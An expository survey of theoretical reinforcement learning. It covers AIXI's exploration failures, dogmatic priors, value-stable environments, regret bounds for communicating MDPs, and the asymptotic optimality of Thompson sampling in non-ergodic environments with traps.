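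A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins on the *merging of opinions* shows when a learner's predictions become accurate about the distant future as well as the next perception. If the learner assigns probability zero only to events whose true probability is zero, then with true probability 1, its probabilities for all events in the infinite future converge uniformly to the true ones. A grain of truth guarantees this condition, since an event with true probability p has a probability of at least w(μ) · p in the mixture. In an example from Leike's thesis, if the true environment never produces a raven that isn't black, the learner's confidence that all ravens are black tends to 1, even though it has seen only finitely many ravens at any time.

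The condition is slightly weaker than a grain of truth. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 2/3 in each cycle until it first goes off, and with probability 1/2 in each cycle after that. A learner that always predicts "on" with probability 1/2 has no grain of truth, because the ratio of the probability it assigns to an unbroken run of "on" to the run's true probability shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer. But with probability 1 the lamp eventually goes off, and from then on the learner's predictions are exactly right.

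A learner's predictions about the whole future can fail to merge with the truth even when its short-term predictions are good. If a coin's bias is a number r that no program can compute, the true source is not on Solomonoff's list. The mixture still predicts the next toss well in all but a vanishing share of steps, because the list contains coins with biases arbitrarily close to r. But it always assigns probability zero to the long-run frequency of heads being exactly r, when the true probability is one. No learner's predictions can merge with the truth in this strong sense for coins of every possible bias.

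All these results carry over to an agent that acts, once its policy is fixed. The policy and the true environment generate one stream of actions and perceptions, and the policy and the mixture generate another. As the agent follows its policy, the probabilities it assigns to the rest of its own stream converge to the true ones. So the value AIXI expects from its own policy converges to the true value of that policy.

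### An action the agent never tries

The bound averages only over histories that the agent's own policy produces. If the policy never takes some action, errors about that action add nothing to the total, however large they are.

Suppose that action a gives a reward of 0.4 per step, and action b would give 1 per step forever. The agent has two hypotheses, which agree about a but not about b. The true hypothesis has a weight of 0.3. The other, with a weight of 0.7, is that b leads to an inescapable state where the reward is always 0. The agent therefore values b at 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 per step, less than the 0.4 it gets from a. A policy that takes a for a while and then switches to b has a value between 0.3 and 0.4, so it is also worse than always taking a.

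The agent takes action a in every step and receives a reward of 0.4. Both hypotheses predict this exactly, so their weights stay at 0.3 and 0.7. The total divergence is zero, well within the bound of −ln 0.3, or 1.2 nats. The agent's model is perfect on the path taken, but it gives probability 0.7 to a disaster that cannot happen, so the agent receives 0.6 less per step than it could.

One step of b would settle the question, but the agent doesn't take it because it believes it could not come back. If it thought it could return to a after a single bad step, trying b would have a value of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4γ, where γ is the discount factor. This is more than 0.4 whenever γ is above 0.36, so any agent that cares moderately about the future would try b once and then stay with it. A Bayesian agent can correct a pessimistic belief if it expects mistakes to do little harm, but a belief that mistakes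 are irreversible keeps it from taking the action that would test that belief.

### Why no prior makes AIXI explore enough

The example depends on an unfavourable prior, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI is not *asymptotically optimal* in the class of all computable environments, whatever positive weights its prior gives them. An agent is asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, in each of them, its expected future reward approaches the best obtainable from its current situation.

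The proof in Leike's thesis uses an environment with two actions. One gives a reward of 1/2 in every step, and the other leads into a corridor that gives no reward and eventually returns the agent to where it started. The later the agent enters the corridor, the longer it is. If the agent enters at step t, only a fraction 1/t of the discounted future remains when it gets out.

AIXI must eventually stop entering the corridor. If it entered infinitely often, the true value of its policy at each entry would be at most 1/t, which tends to zero. Because the agent learns the value of its own policy, the value it expects at those moments would also tend to zero. But the true environment is deterministic, so its weight never falls below its initial value w. The agent can therefore always expect a value of at least w/2 by taking the paying action forever, which contradicts an expected value that tends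 to zero. With a weight of 2^(−20), w/2 is about one in two million, and 1/t drops below that after about two million steps.

A second environment is identical to the first until some time after that visit. From then on, the action that used to lead into the corridor gives a reward of 1 in every step. The agent's history is the same in both environments up to the change, so it behaves the same way. It never takes the changed action, so its history remains the same afterwards. It keeps receiving a reward of 1/2 when it could get 1, and it correctly predicts what it receives.

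Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". At some point the agent judges that exploring further wouldn't increase its expected reward. For every prior, the theorem guarantees such a failure in at least one computable environment. It doesn't show how common these environments are, and it doesn't apply to agents that explore more than their expected reward justifies.

### Priors that lock in a policy

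In 2015 Leike and Hutter showed that an unfavourable prior can make AIXI follow any computable deterministic policy, even a senseless one. For any such policy and any small number ε > 0, they construct a prior that gives positive weight to every computable environment, but under which AIXI follows the policy for as long as it expects a value above ε from doing so. They call this a *dogmatic prior*.

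For each environment ν, the proof adds a copy that behaves exactly like ν while the agent follows the policy, but gives reward 0 forever once the agent deviates. It then moves a share 1 − ε of each original's weight to its copy. While the agent follows the policy, each original and its copy give every perception the same probability, so no evidence can change their relative weights. Deviating is worth at most ε, because the copies would give no further reward and the originals, which hold only a share ε of the weight, could give a value of at most 1. Following the policy has the same value under the originals and the copies, and by assumption that value is above ε, so the agent prefers to follow it.

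With ε = 0.01, an agent that expects even 2% of the maximum reward from a policy will never leave it. The effect on prediction is smaller. Each original environment keeps at least a hundredth of its weight, so the bound on total divergence rises by ln 100, or 4.6 nats. For an environment that had a weight of 2^(−20), the bound rises from 13.9 to 18.5 nats. The dogmatic agent predicts the results of its own behaviour almost as well as any other Bayesian agent, so good predictions don't show that it behaves sensibly.

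AIXI's prior depends on the programming language used to measure the length of programs, and a dogmatic prior corresponds to a language in which the punishing copies are short. A predictor recovers from an odd choice of language after a limited number of errors, but an agent may never recover, because the language affects which evidence it collects. The choice of language is therefore a parameter that matters for AIXI's behaviour, although Hutter described AIXI in 2003 as free of parameters.

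The example of action b needed only two hypotheses and a moderately pessimistic weight, so the problem can arise without an extremely strange language. It is plausible that nobody would choose a language that strange, but ruling out strange languages requires a standard of what is natural, which the definition of AIXI doesn't supply.

### Optimal by its own lights

AIXI makes no mistake when judged by its own prior. If 10,000 worlds were drawn according to the weights in the example, b would lead to a place with no reward for ever in about 7,000 of them. Across all 10,000, an agent that always takes a would get 0.4 on average, while an agent that takes b would get 0.3. By construction, no policy has a higher average value under AIXI's prior than AIXI does. If some actions are irreversible, an agent that tried everything would do badly in many worlds, so it is not foolish to hold back.

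This kind of optimality is only as good as its prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that for every computable policy, even one that always does nothing, there is a prior that gives every computable environment positive weight and under which the policy's average is arbitrarily close to the best possible. Conversely, if the prior used for judging is fixed, some versions of AIXI with other priors have an average arbitrarily close to the worst possible.

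If the agent cares only about its first m steps, one prior makes all policies equally good. For an agent with two actions, each program in the language that defines this prior begins with a string of bits that determines which of the agent's early actions to swap before passing them on to the environment. All these strings have the same weight, so on average the agent's actions don't affect what it should expect, and AIXI's choice depends only on how it breaks ties.

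Hutter also proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But every policy has this property in the class of all computable environments. If policy B does better than policy A in some environment, then at some history A gives some action a higher probability than B does. One computable environment leads to that history, then gives a reward of 1 at every later step if the agent takes that action and 0 at every later step if it takes any other. B does worse than A in that environment, so B does not do at least as well in every environment.

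An agent that avoided choosing a prior by treating all possibilities alike would learn nothing. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of an unknown function whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. A learner has seen that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Of the 19¹⁶ functions that fit these data, exactly one nineteenth give each possible value at 0. A learner that considers all functions equally likely therefore predicts that value no better than it did before it saw any data. Past experience with other functions cannot give the learner a bias toward some values, because the same count applies to the sequence of functions.

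Ebtekar and colleagues accept that a preference for short programs depends on the language. They propose to fix the language by what the learner already has access to, so that a program counts as short if it is easy to specify given all existing information. Another predictor can then do better only to the extent that its code contains extra information about the data. This is reasonable for a learner that only observes, because the data arrive whatever it believes, but it helps an agent less. An agent may start with a better weight if its initial information includes a record of someone taking action b. Otherwise, its prior alone determines whether the evidence ever appears, and a guarantee about predicting the data it does receive cannot correct that.

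### Observations are evidence and actions are not

AIXI's hypotheses give probabilities for perceptions but not for the agent's actions, which come from a separate policy. In *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, Ortega (2026) keeps the mixture over all computable programs but has each hypothesis generate complete histories, including actions. The agent samples a hypothesis according to the current weights and takes the action that hypothesis predicts next, rather than maximising reward.

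Such an agent could easily fool itself. Suppose that two hypotheses, p and q, make the same predictions about how the world responds, but p assigns probability 0.9 to action a and q assigns it 0.1. If the agent weights them equally, it takes a with probability 0.5. If it then treated its own choice as evidence, taking a would shift the odds to 9 to 1 in favour of p. That would make the agent more likely to take a again, and after three such choices the odds would be 729 to 1, even though the agent had learned nothing about the world.

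Ortega therefore treats the agent's actions as *interventions*, which it sets from outside, and updates only on the world's responses:

w(p | h) ∝ w(p) · Πₖ p(oₖ | earlier history, aₖ).

Here oₖ is the observation that follows action aₖ. Each hypothesis is judged only on how well it predicts the observation given the action, so the agent's own actions don't count as evidence. AIXI's weights already follow this rule, because they don't include the probabilities of its actions. The rule matters when a hypothesis also describes behaviour, as it must if the agent is to learn by imitation. The agent observes what other people do, so their actions do count as evidence.

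This allows a guarantee about actions as well as predictions. In Ortega's setting, the history contains places where an action belongs. At each of them, a coin toss decides whether the world fills it in, so that the agent sees the answer, or the agent has to act. The standard of comparison is the action that the world would have written there. If the agent has to act with a fixed probability ρ, the total expected divergence between its action probabilities and the world's is at most

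ρ/(1 − ρ) · (−ln w(μ)),

where μ is now the program that generates the world's part of the history. With a weight of 2^(−20) and a fair coin, the total is again at most 13.9 nats. If the world's action is always determined, this number also limits the expected number of times the agent acts differently. If the agent has to act nine times out of ten, it sees fewer answers and the limit rises to about 125.

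An agent of this kind can learn to take action b without first risking it, if the world fills in b often enough in comparable situations. It doesn't have to believe that b leads to high reward, because it copies the pattern instead of comparing rewards. But the guarantee holds only if the coin toss is independent of the action the world would have written, given what the agent can see, and if the agent doesn't find out in advance whether it will have to act. If the world fills in actions only in easy cases, or if the agent can recognise when it has to act itself, the agent may predict the demonstrations perfectly and still not follow them when it acts.

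Ortega doesn't claim that the agent obtains the best reward or that copying the world's actions is safe. Imitation also doesn't remove the limit on what the agent can learn about the world. Hypotheses can give the same predictions for every response the agent has received but different predictions for actions that nobody has shown it. The agent can distinguish them only from the result of an action for which their predictions differ.

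## Environments that forgive mistakes: learning to act well without the whole truth

AIXI may never try an action because it believes that a mistake would be permanent. If designers know that their agent can make up for any mistake in every environment it might face, they can have it keep testing alternatives and still earn the best possible reward in the long run. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, worked out how forgiving the environments have to be. Their conditions concern rewards, not states, so they can hold even if some situations never recur. An agent can earn the best possible long-run reward without a model that is correct everywhere. If it also loses as little reward as possible while learning, parts of its model stay inaccurate for a very long time.

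### Recovering the reward instead of the state

Ryabko and Hutter judge an agent by its long-run average reward per step. They assume that each environment has a best policy, whose average converges to a limit that no other policy exceeds. An environment is *recoverable* if, after every possible history, some policy can still bring the average up to that limit. The agent need not be able to return to an earlier state.

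Whether the house with the locking door is recoverable depends on how the agent earns points. Suppose the agent earns one point in each cycle in which it sees a lamp that is off. The lamp is off 20% of the time in the first room and 70% in the second, so the best average is 0.7. The agent can reach this average after any history by going to the second room or staying there, so the house is recoverable even though the agent can never go back to the first room. If the agent instead earns a point when the lamp is on, the best average is 0.8, in the first room. An agent that has walked through the door can then earn only 0.3 on average, so the house is not recoverable. In *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, Wang and Si (2026) give a more extreme example, in which the agent's first step decides whether it earns one point per step or nothing forever. No policy does well both in that environment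 and in the one with the two actions swapped.

Recoverability doesn't limit how long the recovery takes. Ryabko and Hutter therefore define a stronger condition, which they explain by comparing two people. Person A takes k steps, possibly all bad, and then finds out how the environment works. Person B has acted optimally from the start. Let Aₙ be the reward that A earns in the next n steps, and Bₙ the reward that B can expect in the same steps. The environment is *value-stable* if, for every ε above zero and every history of A's,

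Pr(Bₙ − Aₙ > d(k) + εn) ≤ φ(n).

Here d(k) is the reward lost in recovering from k bad steps. It must be o(k), meaning that d(k)/k tends to zero. If d(k) is √k, for example, the agent loses 100 points recovering from 10,000 bad steps and 1,000 points recovering from a million. εn allows a small shortfall per step, and φ(n) limits the probability of a larger loss. The sum of φ(n) over all n must be finite, and the same φ must work for every history. Ryabko and Hutter had introduced this condition two years earlier, in *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* (2006), under the name "strong value-stability".

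A policy is *self-optimizing* for a class of environments if its average reward converges to the best possible average in each of them. By Theorem 3, every countable class of value-stable environments has a self-optimizing policy. A class is countable if one can number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on. There are only countably many programs, so a single policy attains the best long-run average reward in every computable environment that is value-stable. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and a computer may not be able to run the policy.

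The corridor that defeats AIXI is harmless by this standard. If an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 enters the corridor at step one million, the corridor has to last only about 131 steps to take up all but a millionth of the agent's discounted future, which is almost everything AIXI tries to maximize. But 131 steps in a million barely change a long-run average, so an agent that tries to maximize that average can keep checking whether the corridor has changed.

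### Alternating between exploitation and tests

The proof of Theorem 3 constructs a policy that alternates between using its current hypothesis and testing more promising ones. The proof is easiest to follow when all the environments are deterministic. In that case, the agent numbers the environments and then proceeds as follows.

1. It takes the first environment that fits its history as its working hypothesis. It acts optimally for that environment until its average reward is within ε of the best average under the hypothesis.
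2. It looks for a rival, which is the first environment that fits the history and has a higher best average. It then acts optimally for the rival.
3. If the rewards fall short of what the rival would give, the agent discards the rival and tries the next one. If they don't, it returns to its working hypothesis and repeats the comparison with a smaller ε.

If the working hypothesis is true, no policy can keep reaching the rival's higher average. The agent therefore discards either the rival or the working hypothesis after finitely many rounds. Only finitely many environments come before the true one in the numbering, so the agent reaches the true hypothesis after finitely many changes, unless it stops earlier at a false one that earns just as much.

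The agent never stops testing rival hypotheses, since there may be infinitely many with a higher best average. Value-stability limits how much reward these tests lose. When the agent starts a test at step k, its earlier actions may have put it in a bad position, so low rewards at first are not evidence against the rival. The agent must therefore allow a shortfall of d(k) before it rejects the rival. It may lose reward again after the test, while it recovers under its working hypothesis. If each loss is about √k, a test after a million steps lowers the average by only about 0.002. The agent also exploits its working hypothesis for long enough before each test that a short test can hardly affect the average.

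In a random environment, an unlucky run of rewards doesn't refute a hypothesis. The agent therefore uses a Bayesian mixture ξ of all the environments, and keeps an environment ν as a candidate while ν(h)/ξ(h) is at least 2^(−s), where h is the history so far. This ratio is the posterior weight of ν divided by its prior weight. With probability 1, the ratio for the true environment stays above some positive number. The tests ensure that if the working hypothesis and its rival both keep surviving, one of them gives probability zero to the kind of infinite history that the true environment produces. The ratio for that hypothesis then tends to zero. Whenever the agent discards its working hypothesis, it raises s by one, which lowers the threshold so that the true environment can become a candidate again if the agent discarded it too early.

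The agent tests only rival environments with a higher best average. If a false environment has the same best average as the true one, and its optimal policy also earns that average in the true environment, nothing in the procedure makes the agent look for the difference. The algorithm of Maillard and colleagues can keep a wrong map of states for the same reason.

Wang and Si use a similar alternation for a more modest goal. Their agent knows a set of possible MDPs and aims for an average reward at least as high as the best obtainable in the least favourable of them. It acts optimally for that MDP and continually checks whether the data still fit. If not, it switches to a standard learning algorithm for the rest of the current stage. Later stages are longer, and false alarms become rarer. While the data fit, the agent meets its target and has no reason to explore. Its expected total shortfall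 from the target therefore stays bounded, whereas the shortfall of an agent that never stops exploring keeps growing.

### An endless row of arms

A finite MDP is value-stable if it is ergodic in Hutter's sense, meaning that some policy visits every state infinitely often. From any state, the agent can reach the states an optimal policy uses, and the expected time to get there doesn't depend on how long it has been acting badly. The reward lost while recovering is therefore at most a constant, which in the house with the two-way door is the reward from a single step.

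Value-stability also covers tasks in which the agent only predicts and its predictions don't affect what it sees, so an agent that learns the true probabilities can predict correctly from the next step on. Ryabko and Hutter also prove that ergodic POMDPs are value-stable if every reward can occur in every state, whatever the agent does.

Their most instructive example has infinitely many states. It is a row of slot-machine arms, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each arm pays one point with its own fixed probability. The agent starts at arm 0. In each step it can play the arm in front of it, move up by one arm, or move down, and moving pays nothing. Suppose arm i pays with probability i/(i+1). The best long-run average is then 1, but no single arm pays that much on average. The best policy must keep moving up forever, while playing each arm long enough that the moves hardly affect the average.

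If "down" always takes the agent back to arm 0, this environment is value-stable. The best policy can climb so slowly that it is never above arm √t at step t. An agent that has wasted 10,000 steps can therefore catch up with one that acted optimally throughout by going down once and climbing 100 arms, which takes about 101 steps.

If "down" moves the agent by only one arm, the environment is still recoverable, but it may no longer be value-stable. Suppose arm 0 always gives a point and the others never do. An agent that has gone up 10,000 times must go down 10,000 times before it scores again, losing another 10,000 points on the way. The delay doesn't change the average reward over an endless future, but the loss during recovery is as large as the number of bad steps, so it isn't o(k).

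### When recovery takes as long as the mistake

Proposition 11 shows why the reward lost in recovering after k steps has to be o(k). The agent has two actions, a and b. Action a always gives a reward of 1. In environment 0, action b never gives a reward. In environment s (s = 1, 2, 3, ...), b gives a reward of 2 if the agent has taken a at least s times and has at some point taken b more times in a row than it has taken a in total. Otherwise b gives nothing. The best average reward is 1 in environment 0 and 2 in all the others. An agent that has taken a for k steps, with k at least s, can start to get the reward of 2 by taking b for about k more steps.

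Suppose the agent has taken action a 1,000 times. To find out whether action b can give a reward of 2, it has to take b 1,001 times in a row. If the true environment is 0, this lowers its average reward from 1 to just under 0.5. The agent then needs about 8,000 more steps of a to bring the average back up to 0.9, after which the next check takes over 9,000 steps of b.

If the agent keeps checking forever, its average reward in environment 0 repeatedly falls below one half and doesn't converge to 1. If it makes its last successful check after taking action *a* *n* times, it never finds the higher reward in environments with *s* above *n*. Therefore, no policy is self-optimizing for the whole class.

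An agent that only had to learn which environment is true could keep checking. It would either find the higher reward or rule out environments 1, 2, 3 and so on, one after another. The difficulty arises because the agent must also keep a high average reward while it learns.

The agent can still reach a weaker goal. By Theorem 4, every countable class of recoverable environments has a policy whose average repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to the best level, though it may drop in between. The policy returns to each environment infinitely often and acts optimally for it until the average is close enough or the evidence against that environment is strong enough. In environment 0, for example, every check halves the agent's average, but the average climbs back toward 1 each time if the agent waits longer and longer between checks.

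Value-stability is sufficient for a self-optimizing policy but not necessary. If the designers know that environment 0 is impossible, the agent can check until b gives a reward of 2 and then take b forever. The losses from its failed checks don't affect its long-run average reward, so a self-optimizing policy exists for the remaining environments, although none of them is value-stable.

Theorem 3 can also fail for classes that are not countable. Suppose the agent earns a point whenever it correctly predicts the next bit of a fixed endless sequence. Every such environment is value-stable, because an agent that knew the sequence could start predicting correctly at once. But, as in Legg's argument about predictors, for every deterministic policy, some sequence contradicts all its predictions, so an agent following that policy earns nothing. Some uncountable classes are still learnable. Ryabko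 and Hutter note that self-optimizing policies were already known for the class of all finite ergodic MDPs, which is uncountable because transition probabilities can be real numbers. They leave open when countability is unnecessary, and whether any useful condition is both necessary and sufficient.

### What an efficient agent has to find out

Theorem 3 gives no rate, but for finite communicating MDPs, theorists now know the best rate possible. Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, consider agents whose regret after T steps grows more slowly than any power of T in every MDP of a class. They prove that such an agent's expected regret in an MDP M of the class is at least K(M) ln T, up to slower-growing terms, where K(M) depends on M. An agent with less regret in M would do badly in some other MDP of the class.

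Their example has ten states in two circles of five. The agent earns an average of 2 points per step on the inner circle and 1 point on the outer circle, and individual rewards vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. In a rival environment, the inner circle is the same but the outer circle pays 2.1 on average. An agent that stays on the inner circle can't tell the two environments apart. If it visits the outer circle only a few times in the rival environment, it may get low rewards by chance and settle on the inner circle, even though the outer one pays more.

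The agent needs about ln T nats of evidence against the rival. If it has gathered only c nats, the rival environment could have produced similar data with probability roughly e^(−c). An agent misled in this way loses reward in proportion to T, so c has to be about ln T to keep the expected loss small. If every reward on the outer circle is 1.1 points higher in the rival, each step there gives an average of 1.1²/2, or about 0.6 nats. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so the agent needs about 23 steps on the outer circle, which is less than five laps, in its first million steps, and about 46 in its first trillion.

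The general bound finds the cheapest way to gather this evidence. Let Δ(x) be the expected reward that the agent loses by taking action x once in a given state, and let μ(x) ln T be the number of times it does so. K(M) is the smallest possible value of

Σₓ μ(x) Δ(x), provided that Σₓ μ(x) D(x) ≥ 1 for every confusing model.

A *confusing model* agrees with the true environment about everything that optimal policies keep visiting, but none of the truly optimal policies is optimal in it. If a false model leaves at least one truly optimal policy optimal, the bound requires no evidence against it. D(x) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of what follows x in the true environment and in the confusing model. The numbers μ(x) must also fit the layout of the environment, because the agent must enter each state as often as it leaves it.

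Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, describes an algorithm that attains the bound. It uses its data to estimate the best way to explore. It explores when the evidence against some confusing model is less than about ln T, and otherwise it usually takes the actions that look best. In every communicating MDP, its regret is K(M) ln T plus terms that grow more slowly. Boone assumes that the agent knows which states and actions exist and that every reward is either 0 or 1. The algorithm is hard to run because even checking whether the agent has enough evidence is computationally intractable in general.

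This rate is consistent with the √T-order regret bound that Ortner and colleagues proved for their algorithm. Their bound holds at a given T for all MDPs of a given size and diameter, while K(M) ln T describes regret in one fixed MDP as T grows, and K(M) can be very large.

The agent also has to keep comparing regions that seem equally good. Suppose two rooms each give an average reward of 0.5 and moving between them gives none. Boone's algorithm moves to the other room when it has visited that room fewer times than the square root of its visits to the current one. If it starts with two visits to each, it leaves one room after 4 visits, the other after 16, then the first again after 256 and the other after 65,536. The agent keeps returning to both rooms forever but moves only four times in its first 66,000 cycles. Earlier algorithms moved about ln T times in T cycles, so the reward they lost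 by moving was enough by itself to exceed the regret bound in this example.

### Accurate where the choice is close

An agent with low regret learns most about the actions that are nearly as good as the best one. Consider an MDP with a single state and three actions, which pay one point with probability 0.5, 0.49 and 0.1. In this case the bound reduces to a theorem that Lai and Robbins proved in 1985. Ignoring lower-order terms, an agent that attains it divides its first million steps like this:

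| Probability of a point | Times tried | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 931,000 | 0.0005 |
| 0.49 | 69,000 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 38 | 0.05 |

The agent tries the second action often because each try loses it only a hundredth of a point and gives very little evidence. A few dozen tries are enough to show that the third action is worse than the best one, and a more accurate estimate would be of little use.

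If the second action gave a reward with probability exactly 0.5, the agent could take it without any loss, and K(M) would fall from about 51 to 1.1. Boone points out that because of such jumps, one can't estimate K(M) just by putting measured frequencies into the formula. His algorithm therefore treats nearly equal actions as equally good until the evidence shows a difference between them.

Every agent with logarithmic regret learns this slowly, whether or not it attains the best constant. Apart from a bounded term, regret is the sum of the losses Δ(x) over all the agent's steps. If regret after T steps is at most C ln T, the agent takes an action that loses Δ at most about C ln T/Δ times on average. With C = 1 and a loss of one point, that limit is about 14 times in the first million steps. An estimate of a probability near one half from 14 tries typically still has an error of about 0.13.

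The estimate still converges if the number of tries grows without limit, so the model can become correct everywhere. But the error after T steps shrinks only like 1/√(ln T). To halve it, the agent needs four times as many tries, which raises the required number of steps to the fourth power. An agent that has taken a million steps would need 10²⁴, which would take about 30 million years at a billion steps per second. An agent that samples all actions in fixed proportions needs only four times as many steps to halve its errors, but its regret grows in proportion to T.

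For some actions, the agent's estimate need not converge. Suppose pulling a lever loses the agent one point and shows a red or a blue picture, with a probability the agent doesn't know. If the agent knows that the pictures never affect its reward, no value of this probability would make the lever worth pulling, so there is no confusing model to rule out. The agent can stop pulling the lever after a few tries without increasing its regret. Its estimate of the probability then stays wrong forever, even though the environment is communicating and the agent could return to the lever at any time.

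### States the agent leaves behind

Boone leaves open what the best regret is in weakly communicating MDPs, which may also contain states that the agent eventually leaves for good, whatever it does. Lee and colleagues show that an agent can find a nearly optimal policy for such an environment from one continuous run, without learning how those transient states work.

Their method uses the fact that if every action keeps a positive probability, the agent always ends up in the same set of recurrent states, whatever the exact probabilities. The agent first acts at random for long enough to leave the transient states. If this takes at most 10 steps on average from any starting point, 140 steps are enough with at least 99% probability. It then acts at random for a second period and lists every state it sees. From then on, it collects data only about the states on its list.

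The agent uses these data to estimate the value of each action without building a model of the transitions. In each listed state, its final policy usually takes the action with the highest estimated value but sometimes picks one at random. The random actions prevent the agent from getting stuck in a part of the environment where the average reward is lower. In every other state, the policy picks each action with equal probability.

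With high probability, the policy's long-run average is within ε of the best possible from every starting state, including the transient ones. The required number of steps grows as 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. To choose the length of each stage, the designers must already know certain properties of the environment, such as how long the agent takes to visit all the recurrent states. If the MDP is communicating, a variant of the method works without this knowledge.

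The policy can act at random in the transient states because the agent will leave them anyway, and a finite delay doesn't change a long-run average. Suppose an entrance hall has two doors, one that opens at once and one that opens only once in a thousand tries. Even if the agent has passed through the hall only once and doesn't know which door is which, its policy is still nearly optimal in long-run average reward. An agent that discounts future rewards would need to know the difference, but by the time it has collected any data about the doors, it may already have left the hall for good.

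## Agents that explore every computable environment, and the danger of traps

AIXI stops exploring when it no longer expects new information to increase its reward. An agent that explores more than its expected reward justifies can avoid this failure, even in environments where situations don't recur and mistakes may be permanent. Several such agents eventually act as well as their current situation allows in every computable environment. But an agent can meet this standard even after a mistake has permanently reduced the reward it can get, and exploring this much tends to lead to such mistakes.

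### Three kinds of asymptotic optimality

Asymptotic optimality requires the gap between the agent's value and the best value obtainable from its current situation to vanish, which can happen in three ways:

- *Strong*: with probability 1, the gap tends to zero.
- *In mean*: the expected gap tends to zero.
- *Weak*: with probability 1, the average gap over all steps so far tends to zero.

Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1, another always gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The table shows which standards an agent meets if it sometimes takes the worse action.

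| When the agent takes the worse action | Weak | In mean | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At step t with probability 1/t, decided on the spot | yes | yes | yes |
| Twice in a row, starting at step t with probability 1/t | yes | yes | no |
| At steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on | yes | no | no |
| Throughout steps 2^k to 2^(k+1), with probability 1/k, decided at step 2^k | no | yes | no |

The agent in the second row fails the strong standard because, infinitely often, its value is at least 0.1 below the best possible value. This happens after the first of its two mistakes, when it is certain to make another.

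Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, point out that an agent counts as optimal even if it enters a "hell" it cannot escape, because no other policy would do better there. They think this is unavoidable for learners in non-ergodic environments.

### What deterministic agents can reach

Lattimore and Hutter prove that, for any computable discounting, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments.

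Suppose "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, three steps down in a row reduce the agent's discounted future reward by 27%, so a strongly asymptotically optimal agent can do this only finitely often. A second environment is identical until after the agent's last such run. From then on, once the agent has taken three steps down in a row, every further step down gives a reward of 1. The agent never discovers this, so its value stays at 1/2 or less, although always going down would have a value of about 0.73.

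The weak standard allows an agent to keep exploring at a decreasing rate, but no computable deterministic policy meets it. As in Legg's argument about predictors, a computable environment can run the agent's program and reward every action except the one the agent takes.

Even if an agent doesn't have to be computable, it can fail to be weakly optimal because it looks too far ahead. If the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)), half the weight remaining at step t lies beyond step 2t. To check whether a long run of "down" leads to more reward, the agent must explore for about as many steps as it has already taken. If it does this infinitely often, its average gap doesn't tend to zero.

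An agent can meet the weak standard when the discount factor is constant. Lattimore and Hutter's agent acts optimally for the first environment on its list that fits the history. At step n, it also starts a burst of exploration with probability 1/n, choosing each action by coin toss for about log n steps.

The agent changes its working model only finitely often, because the true environment is on the list and always fits. If the final model led to a policy that was clearly worse on average than the best one, the agent would start infinitely many bursts at moments when the difference mattered. In each sufficiently long burst, the coin tosses would have a fixed chance of reproducing the best policy for long enough to refute the model. With probability 1, the model would eventually be refuted, so it could not have been final. The agent spends only about a hundred of its first million steps in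 bursts, so exploration has little effect on its average. Replacing the coin tosses with a fixed sequence that is random enough makes the policy deterministic, though still not computable.

### Thompson sampling

*Thompson sampling*, which dates from 1933, was originally a method for choosing between slot machines. In general environments, the agent repeats three steps:

1. It draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current posterior weights.
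2. It follows the best policy for that environment for a stretch long enough that later rewards make up only a small share of the discounted future.
3. It updates the weights and reduces that share, so that later stretches are at least as long.

In the earlier example, action a gives 0.4 per step, and action b would give 1. AIXI never takes b because it assigns a weight of 0.7 to the hypothesis that b leads to an inescapable state with no reward. In each stretch, a Thompson sampler has a 0.3 probability of drawing the true hypothesis, in which case it takes b. After ten stretches, there is a 97% chance that it has tried b.

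*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class of environments, including random ones, under any discounting. Intuitively, the agent can draw three kinds of environment. If the best policy for the drawn environment is also nearly best in the true one, the agent does well. If the drawn environment overestimates the achievable reward, the agent earns less than expected and lowers that environment's weight. An environment that underestimates the achievable reward may keep its weight while the agent follows its policy, but it loses weight when the agent draws a better environment and earns more than the first one predicted. The true environment's weight never tends to zero, so the agent keeps drawing good policies.

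Thompson sampling does not meet the strong standard. Suppose the agent has to take an unrewarded action twice in a row to check whether a better reward has become available. It must keep checking forever, since the reward could appear at any time. After the first action it would do better to turn back, but it has committed to the policy it sampled. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value is then at least 0.045 below the optimal value.

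The agent can also give up a lot of reward to gain information of little value. For example, an agent may face 1,001 slot machines. The first pays 0.99 points, one unknown machine among the others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Over 1,000 steps, a Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward stays with the first machine and loses 10 points compared with always playing the best one. A Thompson sampler tries about 500 machines before it finds the best one, and loses about 500 points.

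If b leads to the state with no reward, a Thompson sampler will still eventually take it. Once there, it is asymptotically optimal, but it earns 0.4 less per step than an agent that always took a, so its regret grows linearly with time. No agent can guarantee sublinear regret if a single action may permanently determine the rewards available to it.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that every agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean, including Thompson sampling, has sublinear regret in a recoverable environment. An environment is recoverable if the best policy can make up for nearly all the value lost through any earlier behaviour, with the remaining loss tending to zero over time. Discounting affects whether this holds. In the house with the two-way door, an agent in the wrong room needs one step to return. With a constant discount factor of 0.9, that step always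 loses 10% of the discounted future reward, so the loss doesn't shrink. If the reward at step t instead has weight e^(−√t)/√t, the agent looks further ahead as it gets older, and by step 10,000 the same step loses only about 0.5%.

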